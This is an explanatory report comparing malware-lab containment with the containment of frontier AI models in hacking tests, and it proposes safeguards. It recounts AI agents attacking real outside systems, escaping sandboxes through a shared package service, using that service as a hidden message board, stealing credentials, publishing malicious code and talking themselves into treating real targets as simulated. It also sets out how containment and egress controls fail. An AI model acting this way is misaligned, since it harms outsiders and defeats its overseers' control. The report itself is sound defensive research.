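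This is closer to biosafety than DETER's classes were, since the grade depends on the harm a model could help cause. But the grades come with less guidance on how to contain a dangerous model during a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for how precisely it defined its containment measures. The measures for ASL-2, the level for less dangerous models, were detailed, while those for ASL-3, which applied to its latest models, were mostly desired outcomes and examples.

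The research organisation RAND (2024) grades the security around a model's weights by who might try to steal them. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop most criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 might stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level builds on the one below, with SL3, SL4 and SL5 requiring two, four and eight independent layers of security. Some experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

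RAND's levels are mainly meant to keep thieves out, while malware labs mainly try to keep a program in. Some measures do both. An air gap blocks traffic in both directions, and a limit on how fast data can leave would slow both a thief and a model trying to copy itself. Other measures are less relevant to a model that attacks outsiders. For instance, SL4 calls for confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the host's owner can't read it. This protects the weights from a dishonest cloud company but doesn't stop the model from attacking a website. The protection isn't fully reliable, either. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two ways for a rogue host to read protected data on AMD's version, one of which also lets the host forge the reports meant to prove the machine is secure.

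### Why a new model has no signature

An antivirus signature is useful because malware spreads as copies. Once someone has analysed the first copy, a scanner can recognise the others without running them. A newly trained model has no earlier copy that anyone has studied. A lab can compute a fingerprint of the weights file, but this only identifies the file. It doesn't reveal what the model can do, and it changes with further training. Every new model would start in class 4 under DETER's definitions.

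Another difference is that DETER's staff would scan a sample to find its class before deciding whether to run it, whereas an AI lab has to run a model before grading it. AISI says it is hard to predict beforehand which tools the model will need, how skilled it will be with them and whether it will pursue goals of its own.

Labs can estimate a new model's risk from earlier models. According to *BioTIER*, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 on biological risk. It had judged 4.7 to be effectively unchanged from 4.6. Such an estimate is a reasonable starting point, but it gives only a minimum, and in its July tests AISI had relied on this kind of judgement for too long. The safer rule is for labs to treat each new model as unknown and relax the isolation only after testing that model. They would then need to test it again after further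 training or if it gets better tools.

DETER's check on outgoing results has no good equivalent for AI models either. A scanner can look for a known worm in a log file, but a model's transcript is supposed to contain code and text that nobody has seen before. Incoming data poses the same problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from AI companies, treats text designed to manipulate a model as a kind of malicious code. It describes reliable detection of such text as an unsolved research problem, and calls for a separate holding area and human review as well as automated checks.

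### When an air gap is practical

A malware sample fits on one computer, so an air gap requires little more than a spare machine and a locked door. A leading AI model needs a large cluster, and most clusters serve customers over the internet. RAND accepted this conflict between isolation and use. Even at SL5, its highest security level, the requirement for isolated weight storage exempts copies in "production use", and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

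The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant for a company's internal work rather than its public service, which makes an air gap more realistic. The company would disconnect its whole development network from outside networks, but could connect several of its own sites with encrypted links. It would keep the weights in separate "enclaves", each in a single building, with hardware limiting how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The limit could rule out training one model across several distant sites. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests carrying updates between the sites on drives once a day.

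The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limit is one million bits per second. Copying them out would take 16 million seconds, about six months. The same line could carry roughly 20,000 words of text per second, enough for many conversations at once. The draft leaves the actual limit open, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work without harming legitimate use.

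However, a limit that protects the weights does almost nothing to contain the model's actions. A 300-character command would cross that line in less than three milliseconds, and a few commands may be enough to damage an outside system. Protecting outsiders requires controlling where commands can go, even if the line is slow.

An air gap is therefore most practical for testing a finished checkpoint. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and the lab can put the practice targets and the software the model needs on the isolated network beforehand. An air gap is less practical during training across several sites, and impossible for a model that is serving the public. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare. A company could isolate a smaller cluster for tests sooner.

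Isolation is harder to arrange for outside testers, because they usually run the sandbox themselves and need a connection to the developer's model. The developer could instead let them build their sandbox inside its isolated cluster and watch through a remote screen, as DETER planned for its researchers. That screen would still link the cluster to the outside, so testers would have to come to the building for any test that needed a true air gap.

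## Can a test be allowed network contact without harming outsiders?

Cutting a lab off from the internet protects outsiders, but it often ruins the experiment. A bot is a program that takes orders over the network from whoever planted it, and a botnet is a large group of computers running the same bot. A bot that can't connect gets no orders and usually does very little. If its connection is unrestricted, it sends real spam and joins real attacks, making the lab part of the botnet. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) sets out this dilemma and describes a system for running malware with limited network contact, which the team had operated for six years.

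Worms are easier to test safely because the lab can redirect their outgoing connections to other machines it owns. GQ began as a system for catching worms, and in early 2006 it caught 66 from 14 families. Bots are harder because their commands are available only from someone else's server.

### Starting with everything blocked

GQ sits between the infected machines and the internet. When an infected machine tries to open a connection, GQ first consults a containment server, a program that decides what to do with it. The analyst writes that program's rules for each kind of malware, roughly as follows:

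1. Block all contact with the outside (default deny).
2. Run the sample and send all its outgoing traffic to a sink server, which accepts anything and gives no meaningful reply.
3. Examine what arrived, and work out which connections fetch orders and which are attacks.
4. Allow the connections that fetch orders, as narrowly as possible. If the bot gets its orders from web addresses that follow a pattern, allow only requests that fit the pattern. Allowing all web traffic could also let out attacks on websites.
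5. Run the sample again, and repeat until the orders get through and the attacks stay inside.

Writing rules for which traffic to allow is mostly manual and can take a long time. Kreibich and colleagues nevertheless thought it was one of the best ways to learn what a sample does, since the analyst has to explain each kind of traffic before allowing it. Reusing old rules saves less work than one might hope, because the labels on samples are unreliable. One sample sometimes behaved like a bot called MegaD and sometimes like another called Grum. If all traffic is blocked unless a rule allows it, using the wrong set of rules will probably spoil the experiment but shouldn't hurt anyone.

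The containment server can reach six verdicts on a connection:

| Verdict | What happens to the connection |
|---|---|
| Forward | It goes to its destination unchanged |
| Rate-limit | It goes through, but only at a restricted rate |
| Drop | GQ blocks it |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination from the one the malware chose |
| Reflect | It goes to a sink server or another stand-in run by the lab |
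| Rewrite | It passes through the containment server, which changes the content |

The containment server can rewrite both what an infected machine sends and what it receives. In one example, when the machine requests a program from a website, the server requests a different program instead, then sends the machine a reply saying the file doesn't exist. The server can also generate all the replies itself, in which case the destination doesn't need to exist.

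### One spambot's traffic

GQ's activity report for one machine infected with Grum, a spam-sending malware program, lists 145,685 connections. Six of them delivered the malware. A newly reset machine requests a sample to run from a web server, and the containment server impersonates that server and supplies Grum. GQ classifies this as a rewrite.

Once Grum was running, it made 682 web connections to its control server, and GQ forwarded them. Grum also made 144,997 connections to deliver email, all of which GQ reflected to a fake mail server. The analysts had configured the fake server to drop some connections at random, and it received 93,112 messages through the rest. Fewer than one connection in 200 left the lab, all of them to the control server.

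Grum's entry in the report shows none of the other three verdicts. By default, the system drops anything the analyst hasn't provided for, and a separate filter limits how often the infected machines can connect to any destination, in case the rules contain a mistake.

Rustock, another spambot, needed looser rules. GQ reflected 280,620 of Rustock's email connections and rewrote 788 web connections to filter the bot's exchanges with its controllers. But GQ also forwarded 287 connections on the port normally used for encrypted web traffic, and the report shows no fixed destination for them. GQ presumably couldn't read their contents.

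### Two surprises

In 2008, Kreibich and colleagues were running bots from the Storm botnet that relayed orders between its operators and the bots that sent spam. The team thought it understood Storm well. The lab's rules let the relay traffic through and sent all other outgoing traffic to the sink. In June, the sink began to receive attempts to log in to file servers. Somebody higher up in the botnet was trying to use the lab's bots to get into other people's websites with known passwords and add malicious code.

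Articles about Storm at the time often said that its relay bots did nothing malicious themselves. An analyst who trusted those articles could easily have written looser rules and let the attacks through. GQ stopped the attacks, which nobody had anticipated, because its rules listed what was allowed rather than what was forbidden.

The second surprise came in June 2009 from a spambot called Waledac. Its bots stopped working when GQ sent their mail to the fake server, because that server didn't give the same greeting as Google's mail server. So the team let one harmless test message through to Gmail. A public blacklist of spam sources soon listed the lab's addresses. Waledac identified itself to mail servers with an unusual word, which Google recognised and reported to the blacklist's operators.

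That message hurt only the lab, but it showed that the team had examined traffic and wrongly judged it harmless. The team stopped allowing such messages and instead changed the fake mail server to fetch the greeting from the real server and repeat it to the bot. The lab's own software still contacted an outsider, but the bot had no control over what that software sent.

### Why the Botlab team stopped

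*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, by John, Moshchuk and colleagues, described a similar system at the University of Washington in 2009. Botlab also sent outgoing mail to a fake server, limited connection rates and let out only traffic that a person had judged safe. Some bots were difficult to study under these restrictions. MegaD first sent a test email to a mail server run by its operators, and its control server gave no further orders until it had confirmed that the email had arrived. The team had to let that email out in order to study MegaD.

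By the time they published, John and colleagues had stopped analysing new samples. Botnets were increasingly encrypting their traffic and updating themselves automatically, so a connection that was harmless one week might not be the next. Even a harmless message to a control server could lead other infected computers to do damage. The team also imagined a botnet whose control messages were also attacks. Such a message would work as an order if the computer receiving it was already in the botnet, and would attack it otherwise. The lab couldn't safely send anything, because it wouldn't know whether the receiving computer was in the botnet.

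John and colleagues let each bot they were already running contact only its current control server, and planned to cut the bot off when that server moved. They gave up on Storm completely because its bots communicated with many other infected computers. They suspected that a determined malware author could make it impossible to study botnets both safely and effectively.

Kreibich and colleagues knew of this argument but were more optimistic. They pointed out that most samples still had control traffic that an analyst could recognise. They also distinguished between getting malware to run properly, which a lab may fail to do, and preventing harm, which they said tight containment could guarantee. The distinction seems right, because a lab that can't tell orders from attacks can always block both and lose the experiment. But "guarantee" seems too strong for a system that forwarded Rustock's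 encrypted connections. The two teams mostly disagree about how often a lab will have to give up the experiment.

### What other researchers were doing

Few published studies described anything as careful as either system. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 36 studies from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of them. Six had used it, 20 didn't describe any, and in the other two the researchers said they had deliberately gone without it. Studies at the most prestigious conferences were not much better, as seven of 11 didn't describe any containment.

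Some of the studies that don't mention containment probably had it. But three quarters of all 36 studies gave the malware internet access, so readers had good reason to want to know whether it was contained. Rossow and colleagues, who included two of GQ's designers, proposed that experiments should at least redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and detect and suppress floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. They also recommended considering internet access, because it makes experiments much more realistic.

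Their own experiments followed this standard but were less strict than GQ's method. They sent harmful traffic to decoy machines and capped bandwidth, but generally allowed web traffic so that bots could receive commands. Even so, only 39.7% of the 10,670 samples they ran showed any network activity. Internet access doesn't help with some samples because they are too old, and their control servers have shut down or defenders have taken them over.

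*Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, 2014) proposed relying more on imitation. The system would first block a connection and check whether the sample became less active. If it did, the system would offer a generic fake server, and then one built to give the replies the sample checks for. It would let the connection out only if both failed, which could happen when the sample needed a decryption key that only its operator had, and it would then watch for signs of harm. In a trial with 600 samples, 390 tried to reach another computer. The researchers had not yet built the firewall that would enforce these decisions.

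Alwabel and colleagues' plan would also scan outgoing traffic for known attacks. They accepted that an unknown attack could get past the scanner, but thought this very unlikely because such attacks were so rare, citing a count of only 18 between 2008 and 2011. AI testers can't assume this, because OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws during the tests in June and July 2026. A filter for known attacks is therefore a weak reason to let a capable model's traffic out.

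### Allowing only the model's own interface

GQ's method ends with one narrow connection, through which the bot receives commands. In a hacking test, the equivalent is the connection to the model's interface (API), the only one that Anthropic wants outside testers to allow by default. This is safer than a bot's connection because the model's developer controls the other end.

Anthropic also wants API keys kept outside the sandbox. A key works like a password, and an agent that found one could use it to start conversations with other models or charge work to the tester's account. A small program outside the sandbox could add the key to each outgoing message, which in GQ's terms would be a rewrite. The tester should also switch off any extras the interface offers, such as web search, because they run on the developer's servers and could reach the internet from there.

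Anthropic believes that cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four of its incidents at Irregular. Default deny also protects against rare behaviour. A tester could watch hundreds of trial runs without seeing a model attack an outsider, so rules that forbid only what went wrong in those trials would miss such an attack. A short list of allowed connections blocks it whether or not anyone has seen it before.

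### Package downloads through a shared service

Many tests need network access beyond the model's interface because agents have to install software. OpenAI provided this through its shared package service. As with GQ's improved mail server, the lab's own software contacts outside systems, but the agents could influence the package service far more than Waledac could influence the mail server.

The agents didn't need to break anything to start misusing the service. According to OpenAI, they all had the same login, which they used to leave files there for other agents to read. By mid-May, they were using the service as a message board. The missing control was a restriction on writing. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and limited the kinds of request agents could make. On July 8, agents found another way to leave messages there.

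OpenAI also had a web cache that gave some agents centrally controlled access to online material. This was another service for bringing material in that also let agents make changes outside. In May, agents used it with credentials they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face.

It would be better to give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages, loaded before the test. The lab would then be reflecting requests for software rather than forwarding them, and agents in different sandboxes would have no shared place to leave messages. To decide which packages to include, the lab could do a few trial runs with the network blocked and list what the agents asked for. This is the same loop GQ uses, but the third step is easier because an agent often writes down why it wants something. Testers shouldn't rely on the explanation alone, but they can check whether the package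 is what the agent describes.

An agent whose network access is blocked may look for another way to finish its task, whereas a bot that can't reach its server usually waits or stops. On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files that were stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was effectively impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to attack the package service to get online. Four days later, another agent couldn't get a database file and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it.

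Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable before they run it. A sink server that intercepts every request is fine for a first look at a bot but poor for a long test of a persistent agent. The tester should either supply what the task requires or change the task.

### Internet access that someone has to justify

In July, AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools. It now requires staff to actively justify internet access, and it is building finer network controls into its practice networks. Anthropic also allows exceptions for its partners' tests of unreleased models, and works with the partner to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

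Both policies are improvements, but needing some internet access does not justify allowing all of it. If agents need tools, the tester can allow only the sites that provide them, though even that may be too broad. GitHub, where programmers share code, hosts many hacking tools, but it was also where AISI's agent tried to get malicious code into a public project. Allowing all traffic to GitHub would have permitted both the tool downloads and the attack. Kreibich and colleagues had the same problem with web traffic and allowed only particular kinds of request. For AISI, that would mean letting agents download public code but not log in, post or upload anything.

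A rule that the agent may only read from the web is hard to enforce, because a web address can carry information out and some sites change their data in response to what looks like a simple request to read a page. It would be safer for a person or a separate program to download the tools and pass them into the sandbox. The agent would have to wait, and the test would be slightly less realistic. These drawbacks seem minor for most hacking tests, which measure how well the agent can break into a practice target that is already inside the sandbox.

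The case for live access is stronger when the internet is part of what the test measures, as in a test of research on the current web. A saved copy of the relevant pages will often do, but it can't show how an agent deals with a site that changes or a person who replies. Like the Botlab team, testers who do need live access have to judge messages that take effect on somebody else's computer, and sometimes the right decision will be not to run the test.

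### Simulating every command

Testers can also remove the real network and have a second language model simulate what the agent sees. When the agent enters a command, the second model writes a plausible result, and no computer runs the command. GQ's containment server could already impersonate a server that didn't exist. Simulation extends that idea to the whole environment, including the agent's own machine.

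*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes three simulated hacking scenarios that Anthropic used to test Hacker-Opus, its deliberately misaligned model. In one, modelled on AISI's incident, Hacker-Opus was told that it had real internet access and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another, modelled on OpenAI's incident, it attacked the software that supplied its packages, stole credentials and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

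The third scenario included notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and decided against it on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus read the notes, checked that the site appeared real and attacked it. Before it was trained on tasks it could cheat on, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

Running these scenarios with a live connection would have been reckless. They were also informative, because Hacker-Opus was very hard to tell from a well-behaved model in ordinary behavioural tests. Simulation is also practical enough to use widely. In other work, Anthropic used its open-source tool Petri to test models for harmful behaviour in a range of simulated workplaces.

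Results from a simulated network are a less reliable guide to what a model would do on the real internet. Anthropic simulated the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

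Simulation also can't measure hacking skill very well. If the agent tries a new attack, the second model has to predict whether it would work, and a convincing description of a break-in isn't evidence that the attack would work on a real server. Tests of skill still require real software for the agent to attack, inside a sandbox that blocks all outside traffic except messages to and from the model.

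## What changes when the program can tell it is being tested?

Simulated networks and fake mail servers are useful only if a program behaves in the lab as it would outside. Much malware checks for signs of a lab and, if it finds any, exits or does nothing of interest, which spoils the analyst's results. In 2026, AI models did roughly the opposite. Their prompts described a closed exercise, and when they reached real systems, they treated those systems as part of it, a mistake that can hurt outsiders.

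### How malware checks for a lab

Malware can look for several kinds of evidence that it is being tested. A virtual machine's simulated hardware differs slightly from real hardware, for instance in how long some operations take. Monitoring tools leave traces. A newly installed test machine has no documents, saved passwords or browsing history, and nobody is moving the mouse. Some samples wait before doing anything malicious, because automated sandboxes often stop after a few minutes.

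Labs respond by making the machine look used. *SoK*, a review of 84 papers on malware sandboxes by Alrawi, Wong and colleagues, also tested how much careful preparation helps. The team ran 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes. One had little more than its default settings. In the other, they installed 18 ordinary programs, added 280 fake documents and some saved passwords, and ran a script that moved the mouse and clicked. On average, 4.5 times as many samples contacted a malicious address in the prepared sandbox. The preparation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two sandboxes were different products that monitored samples differently.

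Many samples still did nothing. In the Formbook family, 70.5% failed to run in the prepared sandbox because they check whether they are being analyzed. In the Blacknet family, 72% crashed because components were missing or the samples didn't work on Windows 10. Either failure can leave an almost empty report, so the analyst can't tell from the report alone whether a sample detected the lab or was broken.

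The surest way to defeat a check for virtual machines is to run the malware on a physical one. Kreibich and colleagues added a group of small, identical computers to GQ. They could switch the computers on and off remotely and reinstall one automatically in about six minutes. Few labs do this, and Alrawi and colleagues found that researchers mostly preferred virtual machines, which are easier to modify and to run in large numbers.

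Longer runs also help against evasion, and they give slow programs time to act. For each of GQ's 66 worms, Kreibich and colleagues recorded the average delay between the infection of one lab machine and the infection of the next. These averages ranged from 4.1 seconds to 459.4 seconds, or almost eight minutes. Worms with the same name could differ widely. For example, one labelled Pinfi took 20 seconds and another took 330.

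Fourteen of the 66 took more than two minutes to spread, the run length that Alrawi and colleagues suggest trying first. A lab that always stopped at two minutes would typically have seen those 14 infect a machine but not spread. Nothing in GQ's data suggests that they were evading analysis, and they may have been slow. One team in the review avoided choosing between short and long runs by saving each machine's state after two minutes and resuming it the next day, repeating this for 33 to 88 days.

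### WannaCry's unregistered domain

WannaCry contained perhaps the best-known sandbox check. Early in its run, it tried to connect to an unregistered web domain with a long, random-looking name. If the connection succeeded, the program exited; otherwise, it went on to spread and encrypt files.

MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who registered the domain on May 12, 2017. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year so that infected computers would contact his server and he could count them. He didn't know that this one would stop the worm. For a while he feared that registering it had triggered the encryption, because an employee told him so. He ran the sample again and nothing happened. Then he changed a setting on his test machine so that the connection would fail, and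 WannaCry encrypted the machine.

Hutchins concluded that WannaCry's domain check was a badly designed test for sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer every request for a domain, even an unregistered one, so a reply from an unregistered domain is a sign that the program is in a lab. The Necurs malware looked up five random domains and exited if they all gave the same address. WannaCry used a single fixed domain, so once Hutchins registered it, infected computers all over the world got the reply that should have come only from a sandbox.

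Nobody has confirmed this theory. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 report for the security company Sophos, considers it more likely than a deliberate off switch but accepts that only WannaCry's creators could settle the question. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory. Researchers routinely register domains that malware contacts, so the creators should have expected someone to register this one quickly, and there were better ways to build either a sandbox test or an off switch. This objection applies equally to both theories, and either could still be true if the creators were careless.

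Whatever its purpose, WannaCry's check could have misled a lab. If the lab's fake internet answered every request, the program would probably have started and exited, and the analyst might have filed it as broken. Hutchins saw what WannaCry did because the connection failed in his lab, as it did on victims' computers. Just after he registered the domain, another analyst asked him for the sample and couldn't get it to do anything.

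### Models that took real systems for an exercise

In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic's prompts said that Claude had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In its July report, Anthropic put most of the blame on this setup. It argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and that this belief was arguably reasonable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdrew much of that defence.

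The July report relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims "about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed." For the September assessment, its researchers tested the models' statements in several ways.

Each command result that Mythos 5 received during its incident was shown on its own to a separate copy of the model. These copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. The model could therefore recognise such evidence in isolation, but during the incident its output clearly identified it in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

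The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing its malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did, although the evidence had kept accumulating. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often when the researchers told it that no operator would read the answer.

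The other models made different mistakes. The research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but mostly treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. So the July explanation, that Claude thought it was in a simulation, fits only two of the four models.

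### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic then reran three of the models from chosen points in their transcripts, after editing what they had seen or written. In longer reruns, a second model simulated the results of further commands.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Details suggesting that the systems were real | It said more often that they might be real, but acted against them about as often |
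| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Research model | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | It never stopped |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It always stopped |
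| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted against the company in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always by only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference, but information that the model lacked permission did. Mythos 5 needed an unambiguous statement. A tester can't count on the real internet to supply either that information or such a statement.

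In the July report, Anthropic also took some comfort from the fact that its most recent model was the one that stopped on its own. The 5.5% figure undermines this, because the reruns suggest that the model was lucky to stop when it did. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance at each step adds up over a long run, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances at different steps are independent.

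Giving the model a way to quit made a much bigger difference. In one set of reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was offline. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working.

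These experiments share a weakness. Each rerun began partway through a transcript that included the model's own earlier misbehaviour, so the model may have been continuing the pattern.

### Did Mythos 5 know?

Anthropic also checked whether the models' internal activity matched what they wrote. One tool turns this activity into a short description in ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real.

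This is weak evidence that the model knew, because the tool can make things up. Some of its descriptions of the model's later answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument at the time, so the tool may only have been summarising the text. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The comparison with separate copies is more convincing because it shows that the model's reading of the evidence was biased, regardless of what the model believed.

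Anthropic did not find a single cause for the bias, but it suggests that training may contribute. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Hacking tests add to the problem because, as Anthropic noted in July, they often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the target is real. Malware labs make their fake machines as convincing as possible, which has little downside when testing malware, but each convincing fake gives a model more reason to doubt that a real target is real.

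### Describing the network or giving an order

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a model has been told it has no internet access and a misconfigured network lets it reach a website, it can resolve the contradiction by deciding that the website is fake. An instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not the website is real.

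Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions. That would have addressed Opus 4.7's mistake more directly, because the model had assumed that anything it could reach under the right name was a permitted target.

The reruns suggest that such instructions work, but less well as the model takes more turns after reading them. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when it took one turn in between, and in 40% when it took three. It never stopped without the message.

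The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single sentence at the start of the prompt could have had much less effect by the end. But Anthropic inserted these messages when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, and an instruction at the start might have kept it from forming one. Testers could state the limits in the prompt and repeat them regularly during the run. Even a 90% success rate is far too low for the instruction to replace a closed network, but adding it takes almost no effort and shouldn't affect how well the model attacks its permitted targets.

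### Are newer models better behaved, or better at spotting tests?

Anthropic ran a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%. All three rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the program running the simulation was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

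The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly identifying the environment as simulated, so their behaviour is less worrying than the same actions on the real internet, but it is hard to know how much less. Mythos 5 went further in 24% of its harmful runs, accepting that the infrastructure was real but explaining away the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

AISI has also compared Mythos 5 with newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree over whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

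Some of Anthropic's evidence favours training. Anthropic replayed three decision points from the real incidents with newer models, using transcripts that included output from both real systems and the fictional exercise. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the next harmful step in roughly 75% to 85% of replays, compared with less than 25% for the models originally involved. Opus 5 was less consistent, and almost never declined at one of the three points. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that reward respecting a boundary. This version had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released version.

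Neither result rules out the other explanation. The replays covered only one step each, and a capture-the-flag task is openly a test, even when its network is real. Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they know they are being evaluated, which would make a dangerous model look safe. But in its hacking simulations, deciding that nothing was real seemed to make models behave worse.

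### What a quiet result proves

If a malware sample does nothing, the analyst has learned only that it did nothing visible on that machine in that time. The analyst can follow up by running the sample in a different environment and, if it becomes active there, comparing the two environments to find out what it was checking for. The analyst can also read the code around the point where the program exits, as Hutchins did with WannaCry. These findings apply only to the version examined. Sophos examined 2,725 altered versions of WannaCry that were circulating in late 2018, and every one bypassed the domain check.

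AI testers can vary the environment too, but they can't read a model's weights to find the condition that made it hold back. A model may also act differently each time it runs the same task. If runs are independent, a tester would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that incidents are rarer than the one in 23,500 runs that Anthropic first found.

Even then, the result would apply only to the tasks in the test. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

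Alrawi and colleagues advise labs to check a sandbox with malware whose behaviour they already know. If a known sample does nothing, the sandbox is at fault. Anthropic had a similar check in its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary models tested attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This showed that the scenario could provoke an attack, so the ordinary models' results are more informative than they would have been alone. They would be less informative for a model that was better than the cheating version at recognising simulations.

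## How does a lab know that its containment is working?

Kreibich and colleagues wanted GQ's containment to be verifiable but admitted they had never built anything to verify it. An analyst could read the containment rules for a bot and expect them to block every attack, but could only find out by running the bot. The team thought a program that generated test traffic for each set of rules would help a lot, but it would be hard to write, partly because the rules were in Python, a general-purpose language. In the meantime, they relied on watching each run closely.

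Anthropic watched its tests less closely. In August 2026, it wrote that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs finished. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, to keep models off the internet.

### Checks before a run

At DETER, an executive committee assessed the security risks of every proposed experiment before approving it. This kind of review can catch a bad plan, but it can't detect that someone has set up a machine differently from the plan. Anthropic's tests at Irregular would probably have passed, because Anthropic believed the machines were offline.

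Anthropic now wants testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Checking once isn't enough, because later changes can open the sandbox. Ostrenga and colleagues reported that DETER had lost isolation only when people modified its control software. After its own incident, OpenAI warned that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is developing tools that use its models to test its research systems regularly for weaknesses.

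The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. That would have exposed the open connection at Irregular within seconds, but it would not have helped OpenAI, whose sandboxes had no direct connection. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on July 6. Testing resumed the next day, and just after midnight on July 8 (UTC) agents got out through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about.

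Anthropic asks testers to have the model probe its own sandbox for unknown flaws before the real test. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely. During this trial, the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

A failed escape is weak evidence that containment works unless the tester repeats the trial many times. Suppose a model would escape in one run in 1,000. A hundred trial runs would then have a 90% chance of producing no escape, while an evaluation of 10,000 runs would almost certainly include one. Anthropic recommends probing at length because evaluations can involve thousands of runs. The model might also fail to escape because it didn't try hard. A tester could check for that by leaving a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox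 and seeing whether the model reports it.

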